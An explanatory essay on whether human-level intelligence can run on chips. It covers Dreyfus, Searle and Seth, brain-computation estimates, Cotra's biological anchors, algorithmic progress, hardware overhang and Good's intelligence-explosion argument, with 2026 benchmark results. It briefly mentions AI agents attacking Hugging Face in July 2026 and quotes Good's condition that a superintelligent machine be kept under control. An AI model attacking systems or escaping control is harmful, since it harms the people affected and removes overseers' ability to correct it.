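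In a 1972 book, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based his objection on everyday skill. An experienced nurse can see that a patient is getting worse before she can say why. Dreyfus thought that such skill comes from having a body and years of practice, and that nobody can write it down as rules for a computer. Chalmers answers that even if the brain doesn't work by applying rules to symbols, it may still be a mechanical system, as an artificial neural network is, and that people can build such systems.

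Developers have since built models that learn from examples instead of following rules written by programmers. Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his day, but his argument has much less force against systems that learn. What he said about bodies still matters for some intellectual work, such as examining a patient or noticing that an experiment has gone wrong, which a model trained mostly on text may do badly. The remedy would probably be other training data, perhaps from cameras and robots, rather than a different material for the model to run on.

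John Searle imagined himself carrying out, step by step, a program for answering questions in Chinese. His answers could be perfect although he didn't understand a word. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. In the same discussion, he thought it obvious that a computer could simulate the operations of the brain.

Searle's Chinese room argument is about understanding, although people often use it as if it were about performance. A correct answer from the room is equally useful to the person who asked whether or not anybody inside understands it, and correct instructions for breaking into a bank's network are equally dangerous.

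### Living systems

Seth defends biological naturalism, the idea that only living systems can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He doesn't insist that such systems be carbon-based, and according to *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, he leaves room for conscious AI that is "in some relevant sense alive". *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a stronger form of the view, Block's "meat hypothesis", on which consciousness depends on particular biological mechanisms in neural tissue as well as on what those mechanisms do.

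These are theories of consciousness, but Seth mentions that consciousness might be useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence. If, for example, planning a child's upbringing required the ability to feel regret, and only living things could feel it, then an AI on chips would be worse at that planning.

If human-level intelligence requires consciousness, machines without it should do worse at some intellectual work, which can be tested. No one has yet identified a kind of intellectual work that machines fail at because they are not conscious. It is also uncertain whether only living systems have the properties needed for consciousness. Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might also occur in non-living systems. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) treats this as an open empirical question that must be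 settled separately for each kind of hardware.

### Energy and the cost claim

Some philosophers argue that energy requirements refute substrate independence. Real information processing needs energy, and the amount depends on the material doing the processing. They conclude that the material matters to thought, whatever is true of idealised machines with unlimited tape and no need for power. Speed and energy use have practical consequences, since an animal that takes an hour to recognise a predator will be eaten and a computer that costs too much to run will be switched off.

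A human brain uses about 20 watts. An artificial neural network the size of a brain, run on the computers of around 2020, would have needed roughly half a gigawatt, which is 25 million times as much and about the output of a nuclear power plant. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, an hour's energy would cost 0.4 cents for the brain and $100,000 for the network.

This argument is serious as an objection to the cost claim but weak as an objection to the performance claim, since the expensive network still does the work. The philosophers who make it generally accept that it does not show AI is impossible. Costs can also fall. According to the forum post *Is the mind a program?* (2024), neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate neurons, can be up to 10,000 times as energy-efficient as ordinary processors. A gain of that size would cut the network's electricity bill from $100,000 an hour to $10.

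But the same post also gives a reason to expect emulation to be difficult. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one program can run on many machines, even though this uses more energy. Nothing in evolution favored that separation. New mechanisms in the brain reuse whatever is already there, so there may be no separate layer of "software" that scientists can copy while ignoring the chemistry underneath. In that case, an emulation would have to include far more detail.

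AI developers don't need to copy the brain, so they can avoid much of the computation that simulating one would require. Chess programs, for example, work without simulating a grandmaster's neurons.

### What chips could do by late 2026

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and its fourth tier contains the hardest, which are research-level. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) put the best score at about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in the top tier, but the correction can't explain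 a rise of more than 90 points.

The organisation ARC Prize tests abstract reasoning with puzzles that need no specialist knowledge. Its January report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), still described the puzzles as hard for AI and easy for humans. Two people had scored 97% and 98% on private tasks from the first version of the test. By July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* reported that the model had scored 97.5% on the first version.

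The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Results depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives scores for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

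| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard figure is the right one for comparing models from different companies. Many news reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the Standard harness. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admitted that its own coverage had done this. On the Standard harness, scores rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

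Astra also learned the games quickly. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who finished it. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing humans from AI.

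People were still much cheaper. ARC Prize paid them about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, enough to pay for nearly 1,500 human attempts, and the test has far fewer games than that. Astra's results on this test support the performance claim much better than the cost claim.

Astra is also unreliable at many tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer work, at about 40 minutes per task. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and points out that ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

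### How far brain emulation has come

Emulation would be a more direct test of substrate independence, but it is far behind. It requires recording a brain's activity, mapping its wiring (a complete map is called a connectome), and building a working model from both, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. The neuron counts below are from the State of Brain Emulation Report (2025).

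| Brain | Neurons | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | About 300 | Complete connectome; models reproduce specific behaviours |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete connectomes; whole-brain models reproduce known circuit activity |
| Mouse | About 70 million | Wiring diagram of part of the visual cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | Modelling the whole brain is out of reach |

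*Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* describes a fly model built from the connectome, in which every neuron follows the same simple rule. Each simulated neuron adds up its incoming signals, loses some of the total over time, and fires when the total passes a threshold. Even with neurons this simple, the model reproduces real circuit activity, which suggests that much of that activity depends on the wiring, as substrate independence predicts. But the model has no body, and nobody has shown that it can do everything a fly does. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* notes that today's connectomes also lack information about key proteins, so modellers have to guess how individual connections behave.

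*Position* (2026), a paper on what AGI still lacks, uses the worm and fly models to defend substrate independence for higher abilities as well. This is optimistic, because no one has emulated an animal that does anything like intellectual work. The paper is more useful for showing what critics of current AI now see as the problem. It argues that language models need a form of memory like the one the brain's hippocampus provides, but does not claim that they need living cells.

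Larger brains will take much longer. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), emulating brains with under a million neurons is possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. For the mouse, Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that imaging alone would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. People would then have to check the traced wiring, which would cost another $7–21 billion. A human brain has over 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, which announced a complete connectome of a male fly, describes modelling the human brain as out of reach.

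If AGI arrives soon, it will almost certainly not be by this route.

### From many tasks to the full range

The performance claim covers all intellectual work, so no list of successes can prove it. Suppose researchers picked 50 kinds of intellectual work at random and a machine matched people at every one. If 6% of all kinds were beyond the machine, the chance of a perfect result would be 0.94^50, or about 4.5%. The researchers could be fairly confident that the machine falls short on less than 6% of kinds.

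Real benchmarks don't justify even that conclusion, because test designers don't pick tasks at random. They prefer problems with short, definite answers that a computer can mark. Tests rarely include tasks like running a school, settling a dispute between colleagues or choosing a research question for the next ten years, and these could be the tasks machines are worst at.

A model's failure on a test is also poor evidence that chips are the wrong material, because the cause may be the software around the model. With the Standard harness, Astra missed more than a third of the marks on ARC-AGI-3. At the same effort, it scored 36 points higher, reaching 98.6%, when the software let it keep its reasoning between moves.

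An opponent of substrate independence therefore needs stronger evidence than a low score, ideally a specific process in neurons that chips cannot approximate and a kind of work that depends on it. So far there is no accepted example. Ordinary chips have turned out to be capable of abstract reasoning and research mathematics, which many people considered good candidates for such work. The performance claim is probably true for most intellectual work, but nobody has shown that it holds for all of it. Whether the cost claim holds varies much more from task to task.

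### The bearing on friendly AI work

If human-level intelligence needed a brain, AGI would be postponed indefinitely, but less general AI could still be dangerous. Machines that never learned to raise children or write great novels, but matched the best people at programming, persuasion and planning, would not be AGI. They could still do enormous harm if their goals were bad. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 needed only a narrow set of skills. The limits of chips would therefore justify delaying friendly AI work only if they ruled out abilities that a dangerous AI would need.

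If human-level intelligence can run on chips, there is one fewer possible reason to expect a long delay before human-level AI. Its arrival date is still uncertain, because the necessary hardware or ideas may be missing.

Substrate independence also means that AGI would be easier to copy and speed up than a person. A human expert takes more than 20 years to raise and educate, and she cannot pass on her skill by copying her brain. The owner of an AI can copy it as soon as there are chips to run it on. And since people can build faster chips but not faster neurons, an AI that started at human speed might later become faster.

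A company that ran 1,000 copies of an AI researcher at ten times human speed would get 10,000 researcher-years of work in a year, if it could divide the work among them. Research that has to be done in sequence would also go faster, since ten years of thinking would take one year, but laboratory experiments would take as long as they do now. Both safety researchers and the teams building the next AI could use such copies.

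## Whether human-level AI is waiting for hardware or for software

If ordinary chips can do most intellectual work, developers who want to build AGI must either lack enough chips or not know how to program them. People have usually tried to find out which by estimating how much computing a human brain does and when machines matched it.

### Estimating the brain's computing power

Brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, so nobody can directly measure their speed in FLOP per second. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge nearby is steel. A builder who studied the steel bridge might become confident that 100,000 bricks are enough, but wouldn't learn whether 20,000 would do. Similarly, an estimate based on the brain gives an amount of computing that would be enough with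 the right software, but a more efficient design might need less.

One way to estimate the brain's computing power is to start with a part whose job computers can already do. The retina detects edges and movement. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) estimates that it makes a million such detections ten times a second, and that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each. Matching the retina therefore takes 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so Moravec put the whole brain at 10^14 instructions per second.

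He had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by size, which gave 10^13, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. The choice of multiplier alone changed the answer tenfold. Both figures also rely on the assumption that the rest of the brain uses its tissue about as efficiently as the retina does.

Another method counts the signals that neurons pass to one another at junctions called synapses. Carlsmith assumes the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 signal per second on average, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. In the simplest model, each signal raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which a computer can represent with one addition, or one FLOP. If capturing what neurons do, including how they learn, took 100 FLOP per signal, the top of the range would rise to 10^17 FLOP per second.

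Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, also counted signals, but assumed that each synapse receives 100 per second. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses, 100 signals and 5 bits per signal, got 2.5 × 10^17, and rounded it to 10^17. His signalling rate was almost certainly too high. Carlsmith cites a calculation that even 1.8 signals per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. At one signal per second, Bostrom's method gives about 2.5 × 10^15.

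Anders Sandberg and Bostrom asked in 2008 how much computing power it would take to emulate a brain, and found that the answer depends enormously on how detailed the emulation must be. The estimates below use slightly different units, but they are so rough that the difference probably matters little.

| Estimate | Basis | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, earlier figure | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | 10^13 |
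| Moravec (1998) | Retina, scaled by size | 10^14 |
| Bostrom (1998) | Moravec's figure up to a full count of signals | 10^14 to 10^17 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | Emulating groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | Emulating individual neurons and their signals | 10^18 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | Emulating single molecules | 10^43 |
| Carlsmith (2020) | Mainly a count of signals | 10^13 to 10^17 |

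Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to do everything a brain does, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. One of his reasons for the ceiling is that erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 2 × 10^22 bits per second.

These are educated guesses, as Carlsmith says repeatedly. Neuroscientists don't know what most circuits in the brain are for, which makes it hard to say which details a model could leave out. In one experiment, researchers applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microchip. They could observe every part of it but failed to work out how it processed information.

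Counting FLOP also leaves out memory. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich once simulated a brain-sized network, and storing the strengths of its synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program had to recreate the network's anatomy at every time step. A computer that reaches 10^15 FLOP per second could therefore still have too little memory to do what a brain does.

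### What the early hardware forecasts got right

Bostrom combined his range with Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every year or two. He predicted that the best supercomputers would reach 10^14 operations per second between 2004 and 2008, and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. Both predictions were correct. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the lower figure in 2005, and by 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could do about 4 × 10^17.

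Bostrom's forecast for software was less accurate. His "wild guess" was that by 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough for programmers to copy them. By 2008 he thought it less likely than not that anyone would build superintelligence by 2033. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, he explains the difference by noting that forecasters can project computing power from a long and steady trend, but it is harder to analyse rigorously how long the software will take.

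Machines matched the brain's estimated speed and AGI did not follow, which rules out the simplest version of the hardware view. The same history better supports a more modest version, that slow computers held back AI research. According to Moravec, the computers available to AI and robotics researchers were stuck at about a million instructions per second until 1990. By the mid-1990s the expensive ones were a hundred times faster, and robots could drive long distances at speed. Bostrom also blamed a lack of computing power for the field's stagnation in the 1970s and 1980s.

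Bostrom's mistake about backpropagation, which trains a network by tracing its errors back through its connections, is also evidence on this question. He said the method worked for networks of a few thousand neurons but scaled badly, and he expected researchers to need other learning rules, closer to the brain's. Developers still use backpropagation to train the largest models, which have many billions of connections. To work at that scale, it needed far more chips and data, along with many improvements to the networks themselves.

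### The computing in a human lifetime

On Carlsmith's figures, Fugaku was fast enough to run a program as capable as a brain. But nobody had such a program, and training one takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

A fairer comparison is therefore between a model's training and a person's whole upbringing. In a billion seconds, or about 32 years, a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second does 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, and that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. Those are about 20 and 500 times what the brain does in 32 years.

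The comparison depends on the brain estimate, but across Carlsmith's whole range, Grok 4's training used more computation than a human brain does in a lifetime. At the top of the range, 10^17 FLOP per second, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4's training used less than one lifetime's worth, and Grok 4's used about five. At the bottom of the range, Grok 4's training used 50,000 lifetimes' worth.

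Neither model was AGI, so a lifetime's worth of computing is not enough with the methods developers were using, unless the brain does considerably more computation than Carlsmith thinks. Computing power may still have been the problem, because evolution has already shaped a baby's brain to learn about faces, speech and moving objects, and the 10^24 FLOP leave out the computation that took. A model also learns different things than a person does, including dozens of languages and a large share of what people have published, but little about physical tasks such as tying shoelaces.

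However, people become competent adults using roughly this much computation, so some way of learning achieves it. If developers found one that worked equally well on chips without evolution's head start, they would already have hundreds of times the computing power it required. The figure that counts against the simple hardware view is therefore also a reason to worry about a sudden discovery.

### Biological anchors

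Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, based a 2020 forecast on numbers like these. She estimated how much compute it would take to train "transformative" AI with 2020 methods, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She then estimated when a developer could afford that compute, allowing for cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms.

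Cotra's lowest estimate of the computing needed was the amount done in one human lifetime, about 10^24 FLOP. Her highest was 10^41 FLOP, the amount done by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. As in Chalmers's argument from evolution, developers with that much computing could presumably do as well as evolution did. Cotra gave these two "anchors" only 5% and 10% of the weight, respectively.

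Most of the rest went to estimates in between, which assumed a model about as large as a brain and varied how long it must act before getting feedback on how well it did. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while one learning to run a company might have to wait a year. If both need feedback the same number of times, training with a year between rounds takes about 30 million times as much computing as training with a second between them, so this assumption matters more than almost anything known about the brain.

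Cotra's median date was about 2050. Similar forecasts had failed before, and in 2021 Yudkowsky objected that the whole approach was unsound. He argued that brains and machines use computation so differently that you can't estimate how much one needs from how much the other needs, just as you can't work out how much petrol a car will use on a journey from how much energy a horse would burn. He thought AGI would come from methods nobody had in 2020, and that the amount of computation they needed would depend on how they worked.

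Karnofsky replied that the anchors were meant to put bounds on the date. This is a good defence of the evolution anchor as a generous upper limit. But it does little to support the 2050 median, which came from the estimates between those bounds, where the assumptions are weakest.

Two years later, Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had lowered her bar for what counts as transformative. It is too early to say that either date is wrong, but the direction of the change favours Yudkowsky, who had expected AGI sooner than her model predicted. Since then, AI has mastered research-level mathematics problems with training runs that cannot have come anywhere near 10^41 FLOP, which is 200 trillion times Grok 4's total. If such models are close to AGI, the highest anchors were much too high, but the long-lesson estimates could still be right if the models lack something that takes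 years of experience to learn.

### How much progress came from better methods

Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and estimated in 2024 that algorithmic efficiency had risen about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.83-fold a year. Training compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude over a similar period. On these figures, better methods would account for a little over four of the roughly 11 orders of magnitude by which effective compute grew, a large share but smaller than that of training compute.

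Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify these ideas. They took a small modern model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more training compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most components made less than a twofold difference. The separate gains multiplied to a 21.7-fold improvement over the older kind of network, but they overlapped, and the real total was 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for untested factors, such as better data, the total stayed below 100, leaving a gap of at least 290-fold between their experiments and the 22,000.

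They attributed most of the missing progress to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. The larger one was the switch from LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time, to transformers, which compare all the words in a passage at once. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage grew steadily as they added compute. They extrapolated that it was about 77-fold at the scale of the largest models of 2017 and several hundredfold at the scale of those of 2023. The other change was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from.

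Suppose, for example, that a new method is no better than the old one at 10^16 FLOP, but its advantage triples with every hundredfold increase in compute. It would be three times as efficient at 10^18 FLOP, nine times at 10^20, and 27 times at 10^22. A university group with a few chips would test it, see no benefit, and drop it, while a company with a large data centre would consider it a major breakthrough.

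Altogether, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For someone who trains only at 10^16 FLOP, the gain may be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain expected from a decade of Moore's law.

The large figures are extrapolations. The biggest models in the experiments had about 29 million adjustable numbers, so the figures depend on the trends holding over several orders of magnitude of compute that nobody tested. LSTMs might also have done better if researchers had tuned them for as many years as transformers. The analysis stops at 2023 and leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A separate estimate suggests that this reasoning helps about as much as using ten times the training compute.

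Still, the direct measurements are hard to reconcile with the view that algorithms improve at a steady yearly rate, independently of hardware. They also show that the yearly rate depends on the baseline. For example, in a series of ever larger models that all use one design, twice as efficient as the standard transformer at every size, algorithmic efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but not at all when measured against standard transformers. Forecasters who project "algorithmic progress" at a fixed annual rate may therefore be counting growth in hardware twice.

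This makes it hard to separate waiting for hardware from waiting for ideas. The old machines could have run a transformer, which suggests that developers lacked only the idea, but on those machines it would have been only modestly better than what they were already running. Newer chips without the transformer would not have brought much progress either.

### Hardware overhang

People worry most about a hardware overhang. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* asks whether someone will discover AI's "secret sauce" only after the processing power to run a human-level mind has become cheap and plentiful. The size of the overhang is the available computing power divided by what the right software would need.

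Suppose somebody discovers how to train an AGI with 10^24 FLOP. A developer able to carry out a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would then have an overhang of 500, meaning 500 times the compute the training requires. If the larger run would take 100 days, the developer's chips perform nearly 6 × 10^19 FLOP per second and could train the AGI in less than five hours. If each copy ran on 10^15 FLOP per second and memory was no obstacle, the same chips could then run almost 58,000 copies at once. AGI would therefore not go through a period of years in which it was too expensive to use.

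A jump this sudden requires three conditions to hold together. One discovery has to supply nearly everything that was missing. It has to work immediately, although most new methods take months of adjustment. And the hardware overhang has to have built up unused, although developers run their chips around the clock on the best methods they have. If the missing ideas come one at a time, each uses up part of the overhang as it arrives.

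The transformer, introduced in 2017, is a useful precedent. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation suggests it was already about 77 times as efficient that year as what came before, which is a large overhang. Yet most people outside the field did not notice until ChatGPT appeared five years later, after developers had trained much larger transformers. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, so the gains came as developers used more computing power.

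If the missing method works well only on enormous computers, a lone programmer with a gaming PC is unlikely to find it and cause a jump. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. Only the richest developers would find such methods, and they would already have the hardware to use them.

### Tracking chips or waiting for an idea

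If hardware is the main limit, outsiders can estimate when training runs will reach a given size by counting chips, data centres and power lines, much as Bostrom projected computing power in 1998. Governments can also influence the pace of progress by controlling chips. Gundlach and colleagues' results imply that these controls would be more effective than they seemed, because restricting compute would slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use.

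Limits on training compute become less effective as methods improve, however. Suppose a government requires a licence for any training run above 10^26 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency rises 2.83-fold a year, two years later developers can reach the same capability without a licence, using about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If efficiency rises 2.1-fold a year, they need about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. To cover the same capabilities, the government would have to lower the threshold severalfold every two years.

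If human-level AI is waiting for a missing idea, observers have far fewer signs of progress to track than if it is waiting for hardware. They can't count the discoveries still to be made, and a team that makes one has commercial reasons to keep it secret. Progress might seem to plateau in the years before the discovery, even as the number of chips grows. An observer who took that plateau as evidence that AGI was far off would become less concerned while the hardware overhang was growing.

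Progress up to late 2026 fits the hardware case better. Models have kept improving as developers added compute and refined their methods, and they have not reached a plateau that would take a new idea to break. But this evidence covers only the progress made so far, and a missing idea might matter only as AI gets close to human level. People who plan around chip counts should keep some effort in reserve for that possibility.

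### Physical limits and shortages

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. That growth can't go on indefinitely because it would need too much electricity. If a training run draws 100 megawatts today, runs always last equally long, and chips do twice as much computing per watt every two years, power use has to grow about 2.9-fold a year. A run three years from now would then draw 2.4 gigawatts, or nearly seven if chips stopped becoming more efficient. Power stations and transmission lines usually take years to build, so a shortage of them could slow AI even if developers had plenty of money and ideas.

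The computer scientist Tim Dettmers thinks chips have nearly stopped improving. He argued in his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that people who expect AGI treat computation as abstract and forget that it is physical. A chip has to fetch data before it can calculate, and fetching takes more time and resources as distance increases. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient but help less with memory, which already takes up almost all the area of a chip. He says engineers could easily build a chip capable of an enormous number of FLOP per second, but could not supply it with data fast enough to use that capacity.

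According to Dettmers, the processors used for AI reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Later gains came from changes that engineers can make only once, such as faster memory and less precise arithmetic. Chips went from storing each number in 16 bits to 8 and then 4. Only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then 1, and Dettmers thinks the drawbacks of those would cancel out the benefits.

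Dettmers's other premise is that steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. Better chips used to supply that growth, and without them developers have to fund it themselves. At a constant price per FLOP, 4.1-fold annual growth in compute would raise the cost of a training run from $1 billion to $17 billion after two years and $280 billion after four. He expected scaling to continue for one or perhaps two more years.

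Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied the same month. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his view that developers use only a small part of what existing chips can do, and that designing software and hardware together could improve performance another tenfold. Together AI sells computing, so it has a commercial interest in this view. Even if Fu is right, a tenfold gain equals only about 20 months of growth at 4.1-fold a year. He and Dettmers debated the question in January on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers again emphasised the resources needed to move data and Fu emphasised wasted performance.

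Even if Dettmers is right about chips, his conclusion about AGI depends on AGI needing much more computing than developers will soon have, and he has long held an unusual view on that point. In 2015 he put the brain at about 10^21 FLOP per second, a million times the amount Carlsmith thought was probably enough. A lifetime at that rate is 10^30 FLOP, or 2,000 Grok 4 training runs. But AI developers don't need to copy the brain, and *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* objects that the 2015 analysis becomes much more reasonable if one replaces "AGI" with "whole brain emulation".

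Part of the 2025 essay also counts against its title. Dettmers writes that small Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai have come close to the best models with modest resources, and that developers who innovate beyond scale might overtake the leaders. If so, progress would continue even if chips stopped improving, and more of it would come from people with new ideas. His definition of AGI is also broader than usual because it includes physical work. He doubts that general-purpose robots will ever replace specialised factory machines, but someone can agree with that and still expect machines to do the full range of intellectual work.

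The prediction about scaling is at least clear enough to be proved wrong. Dettmers found the improvements of 2025 unimpressive, and the pace on Epoch's index has held roughly steady since then. His two-year period ends in December 2027. If developers are by then paying many times more for each new model and getting little improvement, he will have been right about chips, and any further progress towards AGI will have to come mostly from better methods.

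## The argument that intelligence can improve itself

Finding better methods is intellectual work, so a more capable AI might be better at it. If progress in AI comes to depend on such methods, that AI might then help to build one that is more capable still.

### The argument in steps

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued in a few lines that this process would leave human intelligence far behind. His argument can be set out like this:

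1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could.
4. If people designed it, it could therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. The same is true of each machine in turn, and the gains stay large enough and come quickly enough to leave people far behind.
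6. So there will be an "intelligence explosion".

The first statement is a definition, the second is hard to deny, and the next two follow. Good didn't state the fifth, but the conclusion depends on it. He wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue that it may not, because ideas may become harder to find or the process may run short of something it needs.

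Good welcomed the prospect, and began by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*). Many later writers leave out this condition.

### Proportionate gains

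Chalmers divides the path into three stages. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" surpasses the most intelligent person by at least as much as that person surpasses a mouse. He argues that people will build AI, that AI+ will follow within decades, and AI++ within decades of that, unless a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents it.

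The step from AI to AI+ requires an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, since beyond some point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading models come from machine learning, so this step of the argument looks stronger than it did in 2010.

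The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every system designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the newest is over 100 times as intelligent as the first. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every system still improves on its designer, but none ever gets even 22% above the first. An endless series of better machines is therefore not enough for Good's argument.

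"10% more intelligent" has no agreed meaning, and Chalmers admits that his argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. He therefore gives a second version that doesn't rely on a single quantity called intelligence. It depends on there being an ability, perhaps programming, that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems that have it. It also depends on increases in this ability bringing increases in others that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. How many abilities would rise together is an open question, and he finds an increase more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness.

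### Returns on reinvested intelligence

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats self-improvement as an investment problem. An AI can use its intelligence to get better algorithms or more computing power, which make it more intelligent, and then use the added intelligence to do the same again. Yudkowsky called the intelligence gained this way the return on cognitive reinvestment.

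He illustrated the possibilities with a nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called k. If k is below one, the reaction dies out. In Enrico Fermi's first reactor, in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. In a bomb, k might be about 2.3. Similarly, self-improvement might fizzle out, grow steadily like the world economy, or explode.

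The delay between rounds also matters. About 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's reactor came late, and the reaction was slow because it could not sustain itself without them. If k had been 1.0006 even without counting the late neutrons, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that improves by rewriting its own code could progress much faster than one that has to wait for a new chip factory, even if each round brings the same gain.

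#### Evidence from human evolution

In 2013 nobody had seen an AI use its gains in intelligence to improve itself further on any scale, so Yudkowsky looked at how evolution had improved brains. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees'. He took this as evidence against the view that steady gains in intelligence always require exponentially more hardware.

He also argued from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. When a more efficient brain design evolved, our ancestors could have kept the same abilities with a smaller brain and used the saved energy elsewhere, such as in the immune system. Their brains grew instead, which suggests that better design made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. This doesn't show how large the return was, and growth seems to have stopped, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans.

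The timing of human evolution is his other main evidence. By his figures, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years, and the step from there to *Homo sapiens* took 1.8 million. If improvements had been getting much harder to find, the second step might have taken far longer than the first. One reply is that nobody knows whether the two steps were equally large, and that natural selection may have come to favour intelligence more strongly.

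Yudkowsky accepts that selection probably became stronger, but thinks there is a limit to how much this can explain. A mutation that raises fitness by 3% has about a 6% chance of spreading through the population. If it raises fitness by only 0.03%, the chance is 0.06%. If each improvement to the brain had brought a much smaller advantage than the last, evolution would have had great difficulty adding more.

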